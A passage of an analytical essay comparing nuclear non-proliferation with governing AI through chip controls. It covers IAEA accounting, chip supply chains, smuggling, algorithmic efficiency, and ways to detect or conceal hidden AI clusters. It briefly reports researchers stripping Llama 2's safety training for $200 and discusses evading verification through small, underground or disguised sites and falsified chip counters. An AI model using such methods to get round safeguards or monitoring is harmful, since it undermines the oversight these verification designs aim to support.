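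Luck played a large part in several outcomes. A single informant exposed Taiwan's second attempt. Events in Moscow and Havana removed the main reason South Africa's rulers had for the bomb. If Stalin's successors had fought over their arsenal, or the Soviet Union had broken up violently, there might now be well over nine nuclear states. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are one observation, which a single shock could have changed, and the same is true of the decades since. The record shows that wide restraint is possible, but designers of AI rules cannot infer from it how likely that restraint was or would be again.

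### The treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Its end weakens the nuclear powers' case to non-nuclear states, which are still bound by their own promises, because the two largest arsenals no longer have a legal ceiling. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, an analysis of statements at the NPT's review conferences, notes that the NPT paired non-proliferation with disarmament because few people expected the other members to accept a permanent nuclear club, and that disarmament has made relatively little progress.

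The NPT's review conference in spring 2026 ended without consensus, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Members hold these conferences to assess the treaty and agree on further steps. Because they decide by consensus, one government can block the final document, as Russia alone did in 2022. This makes the conferences a weakest-link problem, though all the treaty's obligations stay in force when a conference fails. Still, the members have not agreed on a common programme since 2010, and North Korea has tested four nuclear bombs in that time.

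Iran has refused some nuclear controls while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of which it has been a non-nuclear member since 1970. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and some members of its parliament wanted to leave the treaty altogether. The law was not a notice of withdrawal under Article X, so Iran was still bound by its promise not to build a bomb and its duty to accept safeguards. Meanwhile, inspectors had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A state in this position can keep the legal protection of membership while other governments remain unsure what it is doing, and it can still withdraw later by giving three months' notice.

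## Controlling uranium and controlling chips

Inspectors lost track of 440 kilograms of uranium in Iran, which contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's planning figures. Other governments worry more about that uranium than about what Iranian physicists know because fissile material, unlike knowledge, is an excludable input, meaning that others can keep a state from getting it. Many proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as excludable too. Whether that works depends on how hard the chips are to get and whether a state will keep needing as many of them.

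### Why denial needs an excludable input

If a coalition withholds something that a holdout can copy, replace or make for itself, the coalition's companies lose sales and the holdout loses very little. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses this case to show how hard it is to control an algorithm. Anyone can copy a published method with almost no effort, and one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, and whoever holds it can shut others out by unplugging it. The paper compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rates only computing power as highly excludable.

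Fissile material is not naturally easy to withhold either, since many countries have uranium ore. But most of them lack a plant to enrich it, so exporting countries concentrate on restricting sales of centrifuges, special steel and reprocessing equipment. Pakistan got around those controls, though it took years. Denial can therefore be worthwhile even if a determined state eventually succeeds, as long as the delay gives others enough time to act.

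### How the IAEA counts material

The IAEA's planning figures, which it calls "significant quantities", are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). For uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but a bomb can be made with less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the IAEA's figures by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 of uranium-235. Lower figures would require more inspections. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would roughly double their frequency,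 which would be expensive for an agency that is always short of money.

Inspectors check the material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas, records everything that enters and leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and finds 304 at the end. According to its records it should have 310, so 6 kilograms are missing.

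The missing 6 kilograms may not have been stolen. Plutonium sticks to pipes and leaves with the waste, and no measurement is exact. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when the operator closes the balance. If that applies to the 800 kilograms in the example, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, and a gap of 6 kilograms would be unremarkable. The United States cannot account for a few tonnes of the roughly 750 tonnes of highly enriched uranium it produced for military use. Because accounts alone could miss someone who stole small amounts over time from a large plant, the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras.

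Inspectors must also visit often enough to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency can plan around these numbers because they depend on physics and chemistry and change slowly. AI has no agreed significant quantity. The nearest equivalents are legal thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

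### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that project it. The finished chips go into servers with fast memory, and thousands of servers go into a data centre.

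Very few companies do the hardest parts of making AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one foundry company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot replace the company quickly. Sastry and colleagues point out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By number of manufacturers, chips are easier to control than centrifuge parts. Governments could also leave phones and games consoles alone, because AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips in 2022.

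The comparison with uranium is inexact because chips can be reused, which makes them more like centrifuges than the uranium inside them. A state with 10,000 chips can use them to train one model after another, but it cannot make bomb after bomb from the same 8 kilograms of plutonium, because each bomb uses up its own fissile material. Withholding chips therefore limits how quickly a state can train models and how many copies it can run, but not how many models it can have.

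Plutonium made today will still be usable in a bomb long after the government that made it has gone, but chips fail, and newer ones soon outclass them. If a coalition cut off the chip supply to a holdout that could not make good replacements itself, the holdout's stock would lose value every year.

### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch's data about who owns chips, puts China's share at about 11 per cent when measured by electrical power. China is a distant second by either measure. The AI Index puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when it came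 out in 2022. A share of 11 to 15 per cent would give China the equivalent of about 1.9 to 2.6 million.

The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch's data up to August 2026. They are therefore the states that could most plausibly refuse a limit on frontier AI and continue with what they already have.

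Cutting off the supply of chips and chipmaking machines would work slowly against the United States. The Netherlands could in principle stop supplying the machines and Taiwan the chips, but the United States already has most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan relies on American protection. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An American government that wanted to build AI would have more trouble with its own companies or voters than with foreign suppliers.

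China is more vulnerable because American and Dutch export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. Its main chip designer, Huawei, relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times. This method is slower and ruins more chips, but SMIC used it to make an advanced processor for Huawei's phones in 2023. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The AI Index describes Huawei's share of world computing power as small but growing, and Europe 2031 assumes that China's overall share will reach about 15 per cent by 2031.

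China has also obtained chips that the controls were supposed to keep out. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors that pick up uranium.

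Export controls are weakest after a chip is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that they depend on governments being able to tell who is using the chip, whether it has moved on through a third country, and whether a barred customer is renting it remotely. The controls give governments no way to find this out.

Smaller states cannot match American or Chinese projects, but some could host one. Europe 2031 expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to hold about 11 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, with large data centres planned in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, among others. A government could seize foreign-owned chips on its soil, just as the Acheson-Lilienthal report expected governments to seize atomic plants if international control collapsed. The government would still need engineers who could run a large training project,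 and the chips' owners could stop supplying spare parts and software.

### A training run that needs fewer chips each year

How much a few thousand smuggled or seized chips matter depends on what a state can do with them. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, and that the developers get 40 per cent of that in practice. The run then takes

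10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 289,000 chip-days. On 10,000 chips, it takes 29 days. That many chips would be only about 0.06 per cent of the world total in the AI Index, and the median smuggling estimate for 2024 would be enough for 14 such clusters if every chip matched an H100.

Developers also keep improving model designs, training methods and data, so reaching the same capability takes fewer calculations over time. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that initially takes 10²⁵ FLOP will take 10²⁵/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table shows the effect after three years.

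| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 days |

With a threefold improvement, the state needs 1/27 of the original computation. With a sixfold improvement, it needs 1/216, and even 100 chips could finish in about two weeks. Faster chips would take even less time.

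Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study also led by Ho, found higher rates that were broadly consistent with earlier work. Individual results can look more dramatic. The AI Index cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. But those benchmarks measure only part of a model's capability, and a smaller model does not necessarily need proportionally less compute to train.

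The trend may also slow. Researchers need large clusters to test new methods, and Sastry and colleagues note that some improvements may become visible only at scale. A coalition that stopped its largest training runs might therefore slow the progress in algorithms that would otherwise help a holdout. To do so, it would have to restrict research as well as products, and keep its own discoveries secret. Draft treaties differ on whether to impose these restrictions.

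Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, but physics sets a minimum. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape before they split another atom. Designers can reduce the amount needed by compressing the material or surrounding it with a reflector, but no design works with a few grams. Even the critics who want to cut the IAEA's figures by a factor of eight put the requirement in kilograms. At a threefold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by that factor in less than two years. Any capability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows what that minimum is or how close developers are to it.

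### The level of capability and the lead

A falling requirement is not enough to let a holdout with a few thousand chips overtake the leaders, because they benefit from better algorithms too. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, or fourfold each year. Suppose that a holdout and a leader begin with equal computing power, and that algorithms improve threefold a year for both. If the holdout keeps the same chips, its best model after three years will represent 27 times as much effective computing power as its first. If the leader's computing power grows fourfold each year, its best model will represent 27 × 64 = 1,728 times as much. The holdout will have passed the original danger level easily, but the leader's model will represent 64 times as much effective computing power as the holdout's.

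Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular capability out of reach. A holdout that is 64 times behind may be tolerable if other states mainly fear domination. But if they fear that any system above a certain level could escape control, the leader's progress doesn't protect them, because the holdout still reaches that level.

In the example, the leader stays ahead only because it keeps building larger models. If the members of a coalition freeze their own capability, a holdout with a fixed stock of chips catches up through better algorithms alone. The coalition would have to tighten its control over chips every year to keep the holdout equally far behind.

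### Stolen weights

Sastry and colleagues estimate that a state that steals the weights of a frontier model could need only a few dozen chips to run one copy, whereas a state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium.

A state that steals a model's weights is still limited by its supply of chips. It needs large data centres to serve millions of users or to run thousands of copies as researchers or hackers, and it needs more chips to train a better model than the one it stole. A small holdout with stolen weights would therefore be more likely to cause an accident or a single serious attack than to dominate its neighbours.

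Safety training offers little protection once somebody has the weights. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open model, which then answered most harmful requests. Companies can make theft harder by limiting who can access the weights and how much data can leave the building. But even a coalition that controlled every chip factory in the world would have to guard the weights as closely as the chips.

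### Open models

Developers can also release open models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies do this to attract users, win over programmers or weaken a competitor that charges for access. Export controls can no longer keep a model from a holdout once its weights are public, a problem nuclear suppliers never faced because no company wanted to give plutonium away to the public.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months using different methods. Both figures rely on benchmarks, which may overstate an open model's abilities if its developers trained it with those tests in mind. Even with the longest lag estimated, governments would have less than two years between a dangerous capability first appearing in a closed model and its release to everyone, if nobody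 intervened.

A coalition can forbid its own companies to publish models above a certain level, but a holdout can defeat that rule for everyone by publishing its best model. This is one of the few cases in which a holdout could defeat a control without building anything more advanced than the coalition already has. Governments would therefore need to act before the holdout releases its model.

### Training spread over several sites

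Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own portion of the data, and all of them combine their corrections after every step. Over a slow connection, most chips would spend most of their time waiting. Newer methods let each group work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needed 500 times less communication than ordinary training in their tests.

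The largest public demonstrations have been modest. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, trained on about 1 trillion text fragments using computers on three continents. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/170 of the run in the example. Earlier that year, Sastry and colleagues regarded training on masses of scattered consumer chips as technically infeasible.

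A state that splits training across ten sites with 1,000 chips each still has to obtain 10,000 chips, and it probably loses some efficiency. But small sites are easier to hide and may fall below legal thresholds. A 2023 American order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. A developer could have spread several times that number over smaller sites without reporting any of them as a large cluster. Inspectors would therefore have to look for chips as well as big buildings.

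### Do chip controls buy enough time?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a security analyst, think these problems rule out the nuclear model. In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they write that AI has "no equivalent excludable input" to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually, smugglers to fill part of the gap in the meantime, and better algorithms to make the best chips less important. They also argue that slightly older models will be good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, so a state may not need many advanced chips.

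Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They expect hardware and software progress to weaken control over chips, and they call the public release of weights a serious threat to any system based on chips. They still think governments can regulate computing power more easily than any other input to AI, because chips are physical and countable and a few companies dominate their production. They want to govern only the few general models that need enormous amounts of computing power, which is a narrower aim than the one Horowitz and Kahn attack. They suggest that such measures may determine when a capability spreads and to whom, rather than whether it spreads.

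The claim that AI has no excludable input is therefore too strong for frontier training today. A state that cannot buy from TSMC or ASML has great difficulty building a leading cluster, and China's efforts to get around the controls suggest how valuable the chips are. Horowitz and Kahn are right if the system is meant to keep useful AI from spreading, or to last indefinitely. They say that export controls give the controlling country a limited period of time, and that the question is how to use it.

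The length of that window depends on how far short of chips the holdout is. If a project needs k times as much computing power as the holdout has, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the holdout has to wait

t = ln k / ln g years

A state with one hundredth of the computing power it needs would wait 4.2 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 2.6 years if they became six times as efficient, and 7.8 years if they became 1.8 times as efficient. This assumes the state gets no new chips, learns every improvement in algorithms and steals no weights. More chips or stolen weights would shorten the delay, while slower access to new methods would lengthen it.

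Some supporters of chip controls want to build them into the hardware, for example with chips that count their own calculations or stop at a set limit. This would help against smuggling, since a smuggled chip might not work. But Ansari cites an estimate that such metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread enough. He warns that foundries may not remain so concentrated for that long. After five and a half years of threefold improvement, the run in the example would need only about 690 chip-days, or a week on 100 chips. Chips sold before the change would also still be in use.

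A coalition could respond by lowering its threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect progress to make any fixed threshold outdated soon, and propose an expert panel to revise it as models reach the same test results with less computing power. Lowering the threshold would work for some years, but it would gradually catch more harmless research. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. A threshold that began at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10²³ in a little over four years. By then regulators would have to deal with university laboratories as well as a handful of companies, and perhaps with linked gaming chips that they had never planned to control.

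Denying a state technology also gives it a reason to develop its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that denial strengthens China's incentive to build a supply chain without the United States, although China was working towards one before the controls of October 2022. If China succeeds, a coalition will lose its main way to pressure China, and other states that refuse a limit will be able to buy Chinese chips.

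## Whether a secret AI project would be found in time

Slowing a holdout down helps only if other states find out what it is doing while they can still stop it. Suppose a project needs L months from its first step to a working system. Other states discover it after D months, take A months to agree on a response and need E months to carry it out. They are in time only if

D + A + E < L

Debates about verification tend to focus on D, the time it takes to detect a project, but a coalition that finds a project within a month can still fail if it then spends a year arguing about what to do. Slow inspectors may be good enough if the project takes ten years. Nuclear inspectors therefore start with L, the time a state would need to make a bomb, and work backwards to how quickly they must detect the attempt.

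### The inspectors' deadlines

The IAEA sets a different deadline for each type of material. The table compares these deadlines with the times given earlier for making bomb components.

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
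| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goal for metal fails the timing test, because a state could have its bomb components about three weeks before the deadline. The other two goals leave no time for a response if the state works as fast as the IAEA thinks possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports criticism that the schedule is also out of date, since modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set the schedule. Inspectors partly make up for this with cameras, seals and short-notice visits.

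Inspectors also do not have to measure everything. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants a 90 to 95 per cent chance of catching a theft. Suppose a store holds 200 cans and the operator has tampered with 10 of them. If inspectors pick 41 cans at random, they have a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 10. The method works because the inspectors know where all 200 cans are.

Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under the safeguards that NPT members accept. Inspections may deter such attempts, but states that wanted a bomb could instead build a plant and not declare it.

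### How secret nuclear plants came to light

Iraq ran much of its nuclear weapons programme in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, next to ones they visited regularly. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them special powers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor for a quick bomb, but American-led bombing happened to destroy the equipment it needed.

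An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, though Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Inspectors first visited in February 2003, before the plant had started enriching uranium. Iran could say that it had not missed the deadline for declaring the plant, because its agreement at the time required it to do so only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2009 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Fordow, reportedly after learning that Western agencies had found it.

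Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. Israel found it in time and bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. The IAEA learned of the site from intelligence agencies only after the bombing, and it took about four years, until 2011, to conclude that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Some of the evidence concerned Syria's purchases of large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the use listed in the shipping papers was filtering acid.

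The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states, and found none of them through routine inspections. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it relied on its special powers after the war. The diplomats who wrote the standard safeguards agreement around 1970 expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a complete set of them. They also thought governments would refuse inspectors wider access. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would rest on much the same assumptions.

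The Additional Protocol, created in response to Iraq's secret nuclear program, also obliges states to report uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any other place in the country and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. In Iran they found unexplained man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. The process is still slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared material in 60 of the 132 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The protocol is also nearly untested, because there is no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied.

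### Two separate tasks

In 2023, Baker was cautiously hopeful about verifying rules on AI training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, with devices built into the chips to help inspectors. If engineers developed secure, affordable devices that did not reveal private data, and governments set up a modest inspection system early and expanded it later, he thought the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear material, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

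Baker's conclusion depended on preparations that hardly anybody had begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, distinguishes more sharply between checking what declared chips are doing and making sure that nobody has undeclared ones. A state that cheats will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance on that route. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, a careful cheat has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, and better monitoring of the declared centres would not change that.

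Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on controlling known facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls.

### What a cluster's power use gives away

A large cluster of chips needs a lot of electricity, and a lot of cooling equipment because the chips turn almost all of that electricity into heat. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, Meta's data centre in Utah has the computing power of 151,000 H100 chips, and its computing equipment uses 133 megawatts, or 0.88 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100 equivalents and 237 megawatts, or 1.19 kilowatts each, which is about as much as an average American home uses. The estimates below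 multiply these rates by the number of chips. Cooling would add to them.

| H100 equivalents | Power for computing | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 to 1.2 MW | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 9 to 12 MW | Several hundred other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 100,000 | 90 to 120 MW | The largest data centres, metal smelters |

A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a cluster of 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

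Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the power needed per H100 equivalent will fall. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100 equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building could hold about 23,000 H100 equivalents instead of roughly 10,000.

How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the ceilings on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the chip speeds used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 289 days, and a run of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips about 29 days. Inspectors could enforce the higher limit by looking for sites the size of a factory that uses a lot of power, but for the lower one they would have to find a site that resembles a supermarket. The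 MIRI team's draft treaty has the lower ceiling and would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which is few enough to fit in an office.

### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites are the obvious first tool because they can pass over a country without its government's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the group's analysts find large sites by their chillers, then estimate capacity from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. At Eagle Mountain, they inferred from blurred cooling fans and parked cars that two buildings were in use. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size.

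Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for satellites on this single test and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. A detection program also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with five million buildings, analysts would have 5,000 innocent sites to examine. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would not file honest permits, and it could disguise the building or put it underground. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), even 100,000 H100 equivalents could be placed underwater, though only under demanding conditions, and such a site would be easier to detect during construction than afterwards. If a state hid its chips in an existing warehouse, satellites would have no construction to observe.

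Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it draws power steadily day and night, whereas an office uses much less after dark. Some cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and smelters have equally steady demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and each could look like an AI cluster on an electricity bill. Ansari points out that no published study measures how often monitors would mistake other activities for AI training. The bigger obstacle is that foreign inspectors need a utility's cooperation to get its records. An uncooperative government could forbid the utility to share them, or the project could generate its own power.

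A chip registry would give each new chip an identity that is hard to forge and require its owner to report every sale and move. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips or their memory could count the output and compare it with the registry. This would reveal a shipment that went missing after the registry began, but not chips that had already been hidden or smuggled, or chips made in a state that refused to take part. If China refused, its chipmakers would therefore leave a large gap in the registry. The United States, if it refused, could stop reporting the chips it already had.

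Existing sales records cover most advanced AI chips, but they leave plenty of room for secret projects. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace much of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, since the large sites that Epoch AI has mapped hold only about 15 per cent of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfectly analysed site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it", because AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are sometimes secret.

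Spies and whistleblowers can find sites that satellites and registries miss. A scientist working for the CIA exposed Taiwan's second nuclear programme. A large AI project, like a nuclear programme, needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the names in published lists of contributors and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, not including most of the people who built and ran the data centres. If, for illustration, each participant had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret project in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent with 287 participants and 26 per cent with 30.

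A government hiding an AI project would try to involve fewer people and make them less likely to talk. It could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and tell most of them that the project was legal. AI systems that write code and run experiments also let it use fewer people. Baker and colleagues still consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the quickest measures to set up, because they need no new technology.

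Other governments may not believe intelligence about a secret project. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that no longer existed. If an agency will not reveal its source, a sceptical government has good reason to ask for independent confirmation. Waiting for that confirmation adds to A in the timing test, even when the agency is right. A right to inspect suspected sites at short notice would help, as it does under the Additional Protocol. But inspectors who find an empty hall cannot swab it for traces of a model, as they can for traces of uranium.

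Even with all these methods, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They expect most sites of 10,000 or more to be detectable if no one tries to hide them.

### Checking what a declared data centre computes

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre much as they count cans of plutonium. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips and the operator has tampered with 1,000 of them. A random sample of 230 chips would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that had been tampered with. Inspectors could also compare serial numbers with the registry, install cameras and check the building for hidden rooms.

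But an untouched chip looks the same whether it is running a forbidden training job, a weather forecast or a chatbot. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned but which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what a system might do.

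Inspectors could instead account for the chips' computing time. The operator would declare every large job, and inspectors would rerun samples of the work on a cluster that both sides trusted. They would then use sensors on the power supply or network to check whether the declared jobs explained all the activity. As with nuclear material, the declared and measured totals would not match exactly. If inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of the work in a centre with 100,000 chips, the rest would equal the full-time work of 5,000 chips. That gap could hide a forbidden run, since 5,000 chips could complete the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 58 days.

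Operators have good reason to resist this much access, because a foreign inspector who can examine a model's code and weights may be able to steal them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from ordinary ones and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring of AI would reveal less about other activities. Running an agreed test inside a protected part of the chip and releasing only a pass or fail would also help preserve confidentiality. Several manufacturers sell chips with early versions of this protection, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break it.

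Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. His grades for the main ways of monitoring computation were as follows.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Do not cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised jobs |
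| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough checks | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can divide a job among several companies |
| Chips that count their own calculations | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

In a test where operators were not trying to deceive anyone, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controlled the chip's internal software could probably falsify the count. A stronger design would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip. By one estimate, they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, so space is not the main obstacle. The remaining work is to build a secure version, let hostile experts attack it and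 replace millions of older chips, which on the timetable given earlier would take several years.

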